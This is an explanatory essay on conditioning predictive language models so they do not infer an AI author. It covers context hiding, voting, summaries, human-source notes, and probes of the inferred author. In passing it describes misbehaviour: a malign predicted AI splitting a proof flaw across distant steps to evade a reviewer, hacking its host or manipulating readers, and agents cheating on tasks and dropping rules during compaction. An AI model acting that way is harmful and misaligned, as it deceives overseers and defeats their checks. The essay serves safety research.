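Hiding earlier steps from a model also makes it harder for the model to detect errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". They studied it with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle with twelve pieces on each side takes 168. As in the Hanoi experiment, the model received the strategy in advance and made each move in a separate context.

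In the Hanoi puzzle, the model's mistakes were rare at almost every step. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were easy, but in the larger puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct these moves, because the wrong answer usually wins. According to the formula above, if the right answer has only a 40% chance in each sample, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a bigger lead reduces it further.

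Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by restoring a little context. Their method first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it. The method keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead can reveal that a wrong move leads to a contradiction.

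| Method, with o4-mini | Puzzles solved, 11 pieces a side | Puzzles solved, 12 pieces a side |
|---|---|---|
| One move per context | 14% | 0% |
| One move per context, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| Voting plus eight-move lookahead | 100% | 56% |

This compromise looks promising for the mathematician, because a few neighbouring results reveal much less about the author than the whole file. But it only helps the reviewer catch mistakes that are visible within those few results. Suppose the proofs of Lemmas 2 and 9 rely on slightly different definitions of the same term. A reviewer who sees each lemma with only its neighbours will find nothing wrong with either. A malign author could exploit this by splitting a flaw between distant steps so that each part looks harmless.

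The reviewer therefore needs to see the whole file, and if the reviewer is a model, it will have all the evidence of an AI author that the procedure was supposed to hide. The mathematician can avoid this problem by reading the proofs together herself, since they are hidden only from the model, but this takes time and she may miss a subtle flaw.

Hiding good work may also make later steps worse. GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves in one context than when it made each move separately. Pushkin and Abbé found that when its first predicted move was right, the following moves tended to be right too. Sinha and colleagues found the reverse effect, in which a history of mistakes led to more mistakes. However, a correct first move may also be a sign that the model has understood the position, so we can't conclude that seeing good work caused the improvement.

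### Never feeding results back

Hubinger and colleagues recommend going further than the mathematician does, with a parallel layout in which no run receives another run's results. Every run starts from a prompt that is fairly likely in itself and predicts only a short period. People could get help dividing up the work by asking the model for a document in which researchers describe a promising way to do it.

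This rules out most factored cognition, which relies on passing answers between runs, because any such answer can raise the same objection as a year of research appearing overnight. The objection is stronger when the answer contains more work. A person can find out in less than a minute when a band formed, so feeding that answer into another run is barely evidence of an AI author, while a year of safety research is much stronger evidence. The argument therefore seems convincing for the ambitious projects Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, but weaker for systems that pass along small, ordinary answers. Context hiding falls in between, since each step still receives a few results but never the whole record.

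Passing results along may create another problem if the model is more goal-directed than a pure predictor, because it could choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could happen even in a model that optimizes only its current prediction, if it can't reliably tell which step it is working on.

Some versions of factored cognition also train the model on the answers that the combined runs produce. In *imitative amplification*, for example, a person breaks a question into parts with the model's help, the model learns to imitate the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The AI-written answers become part of the training data and raise the prior odds of an AI author in every context, which hiding earlier results can't undo.

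Hubinger and colleagues still think imitative amplification could conceivably work. If the model only predicts what the training will eventually produce, the result should be no worse than that final product. But if a model at any stage predicts a malign superintelligence instead, that model could corrupt every later stage.

### How many runs are too many

If each separate run independently has a probability p of predicting a malign AI, then

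P(at least one malign prediction in N runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Hubinger and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1/p runs, the number we should expect to make before getting a malign prediction. If p is 0.1%, a hundred runs have a 10% chance of including at least one, a thousand runs have a 63% chance, and three thousand have a 95% chance. The Hanoi system took at least three votes on each of more than a million moves, which makes more than three million runs. To keep the overall risk below 1% over that many runs, p would have to be below about one in 300 million.

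For a short project, splitting can still be much safer. Suppose again that one-tenth of the probability of an AI author belongs to misaligned AIs. With two lemmas visible, the chance of a misaligned author is about 0.04%. Over twelve such runs, the chance that at least one has a misaligned author is about 0.5%. When all twelve lemmas were visible in one context, the chance was 8% for the next step alone.

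The 1/p limit also assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. Suppose we think there is a 0.1% chance that the model treats a malign AI as the author of prompts like ours. If the model itself assigns that probability, each run is a separate draw, and a thousand runs will probably include a bad one. But the model may instead predict a malign AI on every run or on none, and we don't know which. In that case the chance of getting any malign prediction stays at 0.1%, however many runs we make. The expected number of bad runs in a thousand is one in both cases.

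Correlation therefore helps when a single bad answer could cause a disaster, because it makes it much more likely that there are no bad answers, but it hurts when we rely on good runs to outvote bad ones.

### What a majority vote adds

Hubinger and colleagues suggest running similar prompts several times and taking the majority answer. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of a malign prediction, the chance that at least two out of three are malign is about three in a million. Over a thousand subtasks, voting reduces the chance of at least one malign result from 63% to 0.3%, but requires three times as many runs.

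They point out that this works only if a malign answer does no harm before the votes are counted. It wouldn't help if the predicted AI used its turn to hack the computer it was running on. Even reading the answers could be dangerous if one were written to manipulate the reader.

Votes are also harder to count for proofs than for moves in a puzzle. Two correct proofs of the same lemma rarely use the same words, so somebody has to decide whether they agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could make this comparison, but that model would then have several polished proofs in its context. If the proofs are in a formal language, a proof checker can verify each one, so no vote is needed.

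Voting may also make the stored results look less human. In the Hanoi experiment, voting selected a million correct moves from the outputs of a model that sometimes made mistakes. Keeping the combined record out of the context matters more as voting works better.

The hardest problem is that all the votes normally come from the same prompt. If that prompt contains a result that strongly suggests a misaligned author, the result affects every vote, much as a hard position did in Checkers Jumping. Suppose the result makes a misaligned author 60% likely, and such an author always gives the same harmful answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the harmful answer wins 77% of the time, compared with 60% for a single vote.

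More varied voters might help. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tend to struggle with different moves, so a vote between models could correct mistakes that one model keeps making. Such a vote may help less with judging authorship, since Desai and colleagues found that three leading models agreed on who had supplied a document's ideas at least 97% of the time. If those models all see the same suspicious lemma, they will probably draw the same conclusion about who wrote it.

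## Summarising or rewriting earlier results

If a later step needs a result, the mathematician can't hide it from the model, but she can choose how to present it. She might include a two-page proof, a paragraph outlining it, or one line stating its conclusion. Each form gives the model different evidence about the author.

### Four ways to change a result

Shortening a proof leaves fewer words, and so less stylistic evidence of who wrote it. It also makes the amount of work less obvious, since two hundred pages of proofs may become ten pages of notes. The main idea usually survives, because a summariser would cut other material first.

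Paraphrasing removes stock phrases and punctuation habits but keeps the choice of method, the order of the argument and the absence of gaps in it.

If she states only the conclusion, she removes the argument, along with its style and quality. The model's input still includes somebody's claim that the result holds, and anything remarkable about the result itself.

She could also lower the apparent quality by adding a hesitation, a clumsy detour or a gap, but a capable predictor may discount this false evidence of a human author. In an earlier example, an AI left a gap in 1% of proofs and an exceptional human in 10%, so finding a gap divided the odds of an AI author by ten. If the model also assigns a 5% probability to somebody having planted a gap in any given AI-written proof, the chance that such a proof contains a gap rises to about 6%, and finding one cuts the odds by only about 40%. Planted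 mistakes may also harm the work, since Sinha and colleagues found that a history of mistakes led to more mistakes.

### One lemma in four versions

The seventh lemma, which specialists had failed to prove for forty years, is the hardest case. Suppose it states that every number in some infinite set S has at most ten prime factors. The table shows four versions of the lemma that a later step could be given. Its figures are based on prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and assume that an AI author's file would always contain the version shown. The exception is the version that states the lemma as an assumption, which people and AIs are taken to be equally likely to write. The figures leave out evidence from prose style.

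| Version | What the model sees | Human files that would contain it | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Two pages without a gap | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Rough sketch | "Big primes are easy. For small ones reuse the weights from Lemma 2? Constant probably not the best." | 1 in 5,000 | 83% |
| Bare statement | "Lemma 7 (proved). Every number in S has at most ten prime factors." | 1 in 100 | 9% |
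| Assumption | "Assume that every number in S has at most ten prime factors." | As many as AI files | 0.1% |

A sketch of the result does little to hide its superhuman origin. It looks like a person scribbled it, but it contains the idea that nobody had found in forty years, and the model may detect that the idea works.

Including only the statement of a result, without its proof, helps much more, because people claim to have proved famous problems far more often than they prove them. But if one human file in 100 would contain the claim and only one in 10,000 would contain a real proof, 99 out of 100 people making the claim are wrong. The model would then mostly be predicting someone who is mistaken about a famous problem and whose next proof may not be very good.

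The assumption avoids both problems. Mathematicians often assume statements that nobody has proved, and many papers do this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician also loses no rigour, because if the model proves the theorem from the assumption and she has a separate proof of the assumption, the two proofs together prove the theorem.

She could treat all twelve lemmas this way when she asks for the proof of the theorem. That would remove the twelve flawless proofs from the context, but a person would rarely assume twelve unproved statements that fit together perfectly.

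Stating an earlier result as an assumption is enough only when later steps need just the truth of the statement. If Lemma 9 reuses the method from Lemma 7, the model needs to see the method. The statement itself can also be beyond human work, as when Lemma 7 gives an exact formula with constants that nobody would have guessed, and so nobody would have known to assume. Outside mathematics, the next step may need a working program or an experimental design, and assuming that one exists doesn't provide it. In all of these cases, the evidence of an AI author stays in the context whatever form the result takes.

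### Why a summary reveals less on average

Information theory has a general rule about this, the data processing inequality. Suppose an author A writes a text T, and somebody turns T into a summary S without any other information about who wrote it. Then

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; T)

Here I(A; T) is the mutual information between the author and the text, which measures how much reading the text reduces our uncertainty about the author on average. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The rule holds because anybody with the text could produce the summary, so the summary can't contain information about the author that isn't in the text.

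We can also write this with likelihood ratios. If L(t) is the likelihood ratio of a text t and L(s) that of a summary s, then

L(s) = the sum, over all texts t, of P(t | s, human) × L(t)

The summary's ratio is therefore an average of the ratios of the texts that could have led to it, weighted by how probable each text is if a human wrote it. It must lie between the lowest and highest of those ratios.

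In the running example, where humans leave a gap half the time and AIs never do, a flawless proof has a ratio of 2 and a proof with a gap has a ratio of 0. Suppose the mathematician replaces each proof with a line like "Lemma 5 holds", and a human who left a gap would have repaired it before writing that line. The line's ratio is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so it is no evidence about who wrote it. Twelve such lines leave the odds at 1 to 1,000. If the line were "Lemma 5 holds, and the first attempt had no gaps", its ratio would be 2 again.

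Starting from even odds, reading one proof gives 0.31 bits of information about the author on average, while reading only the line "Lemma 5 holds" gives none. In a single case, though, a summary can point more strongly to an AI than the text it came from. In this example, a proof with a gap rules out the AI, but a reader who sees only "Lemma 5 holds" in its place can't rule it out.

The inequality also doesn't prevent errors by a reader who is wrong about how the summary was produced. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested classifiers that guess an author's personal traits from their writing. After a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the authors were older and had stronger moral concerns. The authors hadn't changed, so the rewriting skewed the predictions in a consistent direction.

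By the same inequality, a summary can't contain more information about how to finish proving the theorem than the full proofs do. At best, it omits only what later steps don't need.

### What survives rewording

Experiments suggest that an AI's text still carries evidence of which model wrote it after another model rewrites or summarises it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the evidence lies in which words a model uses. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the texts, and well above chance when it summarised them, which means that the content carries evidence too.

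Asking for short answers in the first place had little effect on how well a classifier could tell which AI wrote them. In a test with four smaller models, limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered its accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. The classifier had thousands of examples of each model's writing, and it distinguished AIs from one another rather than from people. The result is good evidence that the cues to authorship survive, but a model proving the next lemma may not pick up all of them.

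Frontier models can sometimes identify a text's author even after paraphrasing. Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a way to protect the anonymity of human authors. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, and then it and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name the author. For private peer reviews, their success fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's success fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, presumably because a paper's subject and methods help identify its authors. Proofs are more like papers than reviews in this respect. Naming a person is a different task from recognising an AI, but the same researchers found that the best model could detect an AI's plot behind a person's own prose, which suggests that rewording is also a weak way to hide AI authorship.

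*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) comes closest to showing that rewriting a text also changes what a model does with it. In the study, five models compared their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with those of other models. Models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they recognised them as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. Replacing two words of a model's answer with synonyms made the model less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it. People who compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals judged them equally good, so a drop in quality probably doesn't explain the change.

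Mahbub and Feng also had each model rewrite the rival answer in its own style, so that it could no longer tell the two apart by style. They expected this fuller disguise to work even better, but the models recognised their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more. With no difference in style, the models seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

If the mathematician rewords a proof but keeps its approach, and the model would have taken the same approach, the model may still treat the proof as its own kind of work. The experiment doesn't settle whether recognition caused the preference, since unfamiliar words alone might have made an answer less appealing. It also measured favouritism towards an answer, which is very different from adopting an AI author's aims.

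### What summaries lose in long tasks

Software that runs AI agents on long tasks already has a model summarise everything so far when the context fills up, then continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If agents can't continue well from summaries, summarising will make the mathematician's work worse, whatever protection it provides.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could still finish a task after a model summarised its earlier work. They used 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work, all of which the agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run partway through, had a model cut its history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent finish from the summary. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% of the time with summaries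 by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, so some of the failures might have happened without any summary.

The effect of summarising later depended heavily on what the agent had saved outside its context. In web search, where the findings exist only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because much of the progress was already in the saved code. The mathematician's finished lemmas are like the saved code, since she can paste any of them back in, while her failed attempts are more like the search findings. Chen and colleagues found that failed runs repeated finished work more often when the summary had omitted something critical.

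Summaries also turned guesses into facts. This mistake appeared in 56.7% of the failed runs that stopped early and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. In the lemmas, "the bound is probably ten" might become "the bound is ten", and dropping the word "assume" would turn the fourth version of Lemma 7 into the third. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that this is hard to undo because each summary is both the only record of the steps before it and the input to the next summary, so later steps treat anything in it as established.

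A summary that leaves out doubts and failed attempts could make the file look more like an AI's work, just as deleting the drafts with gaps did.

Summaries can also drop instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its behaviour under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet and no wrapping of the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

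This loss barely showed in the scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens at once, performed about the same whether the software summarised often or rarely. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build but more than a third of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Agents can recover what to build from their files, but the other instructions often exist only in the conversation. In the mathematician's case, summaries would be most likely to lose instructions such as "report any step you are unsure of".

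It is less clear that losing the rules made agents behave worse. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first summary, so losing the rules can't have started it. They suggest that breaking a rule may instead lead an agent to leave it out of the summary, because the agent has little reason to repeat a rule it is already breaking. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues measured who the agents thought was the author of the work, so the effect of compaction on that inference is still unknown.

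### Who writes the summary

The data processing inequality limits what a summary can reveal about the author of the original. But the summary also has its own author, and a model reading it may infer that author instead. If a model writes the summaries, it can reintroduce AI style that the mathematician had removed from the context. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of documents in which a model had worded or edited a person's ideas, even though some of the edits were very light.

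The model that summarises the proof of Lemma 7 needs the full proof in its context, so it assigns a 91% probability to an AI author. If one-tenth of that probability is on misaligned AIs, there is a 9% chance that the model writes the summary as a misaligned AI would. Hubinger and colleagues argue that to trust a predictor's step-by-step reasoning, we need to know what kind of reasoner it was predicting at each step. Summarising is one of those steps. It moves the risk from the next proof to the summary, which may still be an improvement, because the mathematician can check one line against a proof more easily than she can check a new proof.

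A summary can also pass on an honest mistake. Suppose the proof of Lemma 5 works only for numbers above 100, but its last line states the result for all numbers. A summary that keeps only the last line omits the rest of the proof, which is the only text where the mistake could be found later.

Having a smaller model summarise earlier results is cheaper, and its summaries may look less superhuman, but the larger model that relies on them can do worse. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for larger models that were reproducing research papers. Opus 4.6 did about as well as it did with its own summaries, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain the difference.

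Models tend to change a text's meaning even when asked only to reword it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked a model to revise essays people wrote in 2021, following feedback from human readers, and found large changes in content and meaning. In their separate study of people writing with a model's help, heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. A proof has less room for such changes, but replacing "for some" with "for every" is enough to invalidate it.

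A human summariser avoids the AI style and can't slip into writing as a misaligned AI, but takes a long time. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. They estimated that having people read whole books to write or judge the summaries would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their method.

Instead, the model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People judged each intermediate summary only against the text it directly summarised, so they didn't need to read the book. To test the final summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries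 were much worse than those written by people.

The model in that study is long out of date, but its errors are still instructive. Summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also point out that a chapter summary may leave out a small detail that becomes important only later, as in a mystery novel. A person summarising Lemma 2 could likewise leave out a remark from its proof because she doesn't yet know that Lemma 9 will depend on it.

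People and models can share the work. Wu and colleagues note that a person who has the lower-level summaries can quickly write the next one and trace a doubtful claim back to the original text. The mathematician could let a model write notes on each proof, then use them to write, in her own words, the version used in later steps. Her version would still contain any error in the notes that she didn't catch by checking the proofs.

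Most of the lemmas don't need a summary. The mathematician had to state each lemma before asking for its proof, so she can paste her own statement into the next context once she has checked the proof. That statement contains none of the model's style and nothing a misaligned author could have changed. Research projects rarely work this way, because usually nobody could have written down the result of a step in advance.

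## Naming a human source and checking what the model infers

When a later step needs the full proofs, the mathematician can't hide or shorten them, but she can add text that makes human authorship less surprising.

### A note at the top of the file

Suppose she types this above the lemmas: "Joint notes of the Thursday group, 2019 to 2022. Nine authors. Two referees checked every proof." We would expect a file like that to have few gaps. If s is the note and r stands for all twelve results, the odds are

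P(AI | s, r) / P(human | s, r) = P(AI) / P(human) × P(s | AI) / P(s | human) × P(r | s, AI) / P(r | s, human)

The note helps by lowering the last ratio. Without the note, the running example assumes that a human writes twelve flawless proofs one time in 4,096, which makes an AI author 80% likely. If nine authors and two referees produce a flawless file half the time, the ratio falls from 4,096 to 2. The chance of an AI author is then 0.2%, provided that such notes are equally common on human and AI files.

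The note doesn't have to be very reliable. If only one in ten of these notes on human files is true, about one in 20 human files with a note is still flawless, and the chance of an AI author is 2%.

The higher the ratio P(s | AI) / P(s | human), the less the note helps. People rarely put such a grand description on a working file, but somebody passing off an AI's work might. If the note appears on one human file in 10,000 and one AI file in 100, the chance of an AI author goes back up to 17%. If the AI could fake whatever the mathematician might type, and always did, the chance would be 95%, which is higher than with no note. So she should prefer a dull explanation to an impressive one. "Revised after comments from two colleagues" appears on plenty of human files and accounts for much of the polish.

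Even with a perfect explanation, the odds that an AI wrote the text can't fall below 1 to 1,000 here, because an AI could have faked both the note and the proofs.

The note also has to fit the rest of the file. Nine authors would not all write in the same voice, and a date range of three years conflicts with timestamps a minute apart. She cannot count on dates to outweigh an AI's prose style either, because changing the years barely affected the strongest models' verdicts in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

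An older model, a version of GPT-3.5, used dates erratically when Hubinger and colleagues asked it whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

One proposal for making dates and sources more credible is to train a model on documents tagged with their true date and web address. Developers would commit to never putting a false tag in the training data, so that the model learns to rely on the tags. A user could then attach a false tag to a prompt without weakening that reliance, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data and not any text that resembles it.

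### When the model takes the file for fiction or a prompt

A model might accept that people wrote the file but not that it records real work. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title of a serious book or an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations that a joke wouldn't produce, such as the same post on several different days, technical reviews from other sources and cryptographically signed endorsements. They expect this problem to be manageable. But each added observation has to be likely in a world where people did the work, or it creates the same problem as the grand note.

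The model could also infer that the text is a prompt. If the file is improbable enough as a real document, the best explanation may be that somebody assembled it to get an answer from a language model, which is true. The model might then continue the prompt instead of answering it, for example by writing a request for a thirteenth lemma after the twelfth proof.

One possible defence is to train a second model to distinguish real documents from prompts, and use only contexts it classifies as real. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work, because some features of the real world are much easier to check than to fake. They are more hopeful about a model that detects the prompt but still predicts what would follow if the document were real. They expect companies to fix this problem for commercial reasons, as they do the problem of a model predicting itself.

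Chat assistants generally answer requests rather than extend them, but that doesn't make the note effective. An assistant that recognises the whole file as a prompt can prove the next lemma without believing what the note says about the Thursday group.

The mathematician could instead tell the truth by writing that a familiar assistant produced the proofs and she checked them. This no longer presents the author as human, but it may steer the model away from predicting stranger AIs. As a similar backstop, Hubinger and colleagues propose including evidence that people in the predicted world build AI by a relatively safe method. This evidence helps if the model is unsure whether the method works. If the model is certain that the method fails, a report of its success makes the model more likely to infer error or manipulation.

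### Asking for less

A request is also evidence about the author. If the mathematician asks for a proof worthy of a Fields Medal, she is conditioning the model on a document that very few people could write. If the model can produce only good graduate-level work, her request raises the probability it assigns to an AI author without improving the proof.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise never asking a model for more ability than it has. To find the right level, they suggest listing requests from most to least likely, measuring how much the answers improve along the list, and stopping when they no longer do.

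Suppose 45% of the model's proofs pass a proof checker when the prompt presents them as a graduate student's work. The share rises to 60% for an experienced mathematician and 70% for a leading specialist, then stays at 70% for a team of prize winners. She should ask for the specialist. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, she would need about 350 test lemmas for each request, and about 2,000 for a rise from 70% to 74%.

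The mathematician can also ask for less. She could ask the model which of three strategies for her theorem looks most promising, and then write the proof herself. Hubinger and colleagues would similarly ask a model how best to condition models like itself before asking it to solve the alignment problem, because people are more likely to make progress on the first question. Even this request needs some assurance that the model is predicting people, and the predicted researchers might answer that they don't know.

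Asking for less removes only the evidence in the request, since the twelve flawless proofs are still in the file. Future proofs may look more human, because a model predicting an ordinary mathematician should leave more gaps, but not if she repairs every gap before pasting the proof in. Once a model's abilities exceed the max-human level, she also has to leave some of those abilities unused.

### Measuring the inferred author after each step

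The probabilities in the running example are assumptions, and with a real model the mathematician would have to measure them. After each step, she could copy the context, add "This file was written by" at the end, and compare the probabilities of "an AI" and "a mathematician" as the next words. She would then delete the copy so that the added words don't become part of the file. Hubinger and colleagues list a version of this measurement among their open problems, asking how step-by-step reasoning changes the probability of "this was written by an AI".

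If the measured chance of an AI author exceeds a limit, she resets the context, keeping only the results the next step needs. In the running example, a 5% limit allows five flawless proofs (3.1%) but not six (6.0%). After the sixth, she starts a new context with two of the proofs, which brings the chance back to 0.4% and leaves room for three more.

The rule becomes much stricter if the prose also sounds like an AI's. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 23 for style, the chance is 4.4% after one proof and 8.4% after two. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, the chance is 9% before she pastes in anything, so no reset could satisfy the rule. She could instead limit how far the chance rises above its starting value. But no version of the rule helps with the proof of the theorem, which needs all twelve lemmas at once.

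Training a model on documents tagged with their date and web address would allow another check on what it infers. If developers placed the tags at random points in the training text, a user could insert a tag's opening marker anywhere in a file and see which date and address the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest tagging known AI output in the training data, which might reveal when a model is predicting another model's output.

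### GPT-3.5 on its own article

In the simplest form of the measurement, GPT-3.5 was given the title "The future of AI" and wrote a short article about jobs and the misuse of AI. When "This article was written by" followed the article, the model added "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the title, with no article in between, it added "[Sophia]".

The model may have changed its answer because the article read like an AI's work. But Hubinger and colleagues caution that the position of the question could also explain the difference, since articles that end by naming their author may mostly be AI-written. The model's further training might also have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they repeated the test later, they got different outputs, apparently because the company had changed the model.

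The trial also recorded only the most probable answer, so we can't tell whether the probability of an AI author was 40% or 99%. A better test would put the same question at the end of human-written articles matched for subject and length. If the question's position caused the answer, the model would name an AI writer for those articles too.

### Whether the answer matches what the model represents

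*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested almost exactly the measurement the mathematician would use. Laubrock asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their further-trained versions, whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The score was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human". He also trained probes to detect AI authorship from each model's internal activity while it processed the same prompts.

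The table converts the median results into the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 50%.

| Texts | Probe | Answers of base models | Answers of further-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, 25 words each | 83% | 44% | 31% |
| Local newspaper articles | 97% | 51% | 44% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | 56% | 49% |

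The models' internal activity contained plenty of information about who wrote the texts, but their answers mostly didn't reflect it. For the chat messages, the further-trained models tended to give human messages higher AI scores than AI-written ones, and changing the cutoff can't correct a reversed ranking.

To find the source of the change, Laubrock then swapped internal activity between the base and further-trained versions of two models. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the activity at the words of the text made almost no difference to the answers. Swapping it at the words after the text, which contained the question and the cue to answer, transferred most or all of the difference. So further training had mainly changed how the models use the text when processing the question. The mathematician's next request will differ from the question about authorship, and the model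 may use the same file quite differently when processing it. A low score on her check is therefore weak evidence that the next proof will be written as a human would write it.

The size of the score is also hard to interpret. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16. It multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4 in the base models, and by between 39 and about 56,000 in five of the six further-trained models. Naming the human share first cut the multiplier for one of these models, Gemma 3 4B, from about 42,000 to about 270. Laubrock suggests that such a model may treat the sentence about shares partly as a hint about the expected answer. A note about the Thursday group could also act as a hint, and lower the measured chance of an AI author much more than it changes what the model writes.

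These models were small, and the results may not carry over to models that can prove hard lemmas. In a pilot with larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But the confidence ratings from Opus 4.6 ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, so its main problem seems to have been its threshold for calling a message AI-written. Desai and colleagues got much better results with newer models, longer documents and a prompt that made the model rate the strength of each piece of evidence before weighing it all together.

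Asking a model "did you write this?" instead doesn't solve the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports disagreement over whether models recognise their own text at all. Ackerman and Panickssery found a modest ability in one small chat model, but in *Know Thyself?* (2025) most models scored below the study's 90% baseline, and some almost never claimed a text as theirs, even when they had written it. As with authorship in general, a model may represent more than it reports. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites work in which editing a model's internal activity brought out a signal of self-recognition.

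Some evidence suggests that a model's claims about who wrote a text can track how it predicts that text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a model write as ten characters, then asked it which texts were its own. The model claimed a text less often when it was much more uncertain about the next words reading as the usual assistant than reading as the character who wrote them. The correlation was −0.88, but the study didn't identify the mechanism.

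However, resetting the context might change such claims. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can check a reply against their earlier internal activity to tell whether they intended it or somebody else inserted it. Proofs pasted into a new context have no such activity to check against, so the model might deny writing them after a reset, even though their style and quality still point to an AI.

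### Probes and predictions

A probe doesn't rely on the model's answer, but it has to suit the material. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to the chat messages, it ranked them backwards in the models he tested. The mathematician would need a probe trained on proofs by people and by AIs. No specialist had managed to prove the seventh lemma, so there are no human proofs of it to train on.

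Training the model to answer correctly has the same weakness. Training one model on about 2,000 labelled news texts greatly improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages became worse than chance.

An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the detected information when it writes the next proof. In Laubrock's tests, simple word counts detected AI texts about as well as the probes did, and a probe that finds the same cues inside a model shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, the mathematician would have to subtract the signal, as in the proposed experiment with a vector for "an AI wrote this".

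She also shouldn't keep rewording a file until it passes. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing by mistake, independently of the others, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

It may be better to work out the inferred author from the model's predictions. Suppose mathematicians often add a remark about a step they are unsure of, and AIs rarely do. She could sample several hundred continuations of the file and count these remarks, then repeat this with a note naming a human author and with one naming an AI. If the shares are c for the plain file, h with the human note and a with the AI note, the chance of an AI author is roughly

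p = (h − c) / (h − a)

Shares of 14%, 20% and 2% give an estimate of 33%. This would be too low if the model still assigned some probability to a nonhuman author despite the note naming a human one, which is likely because twelve flawless proofs follow the note.
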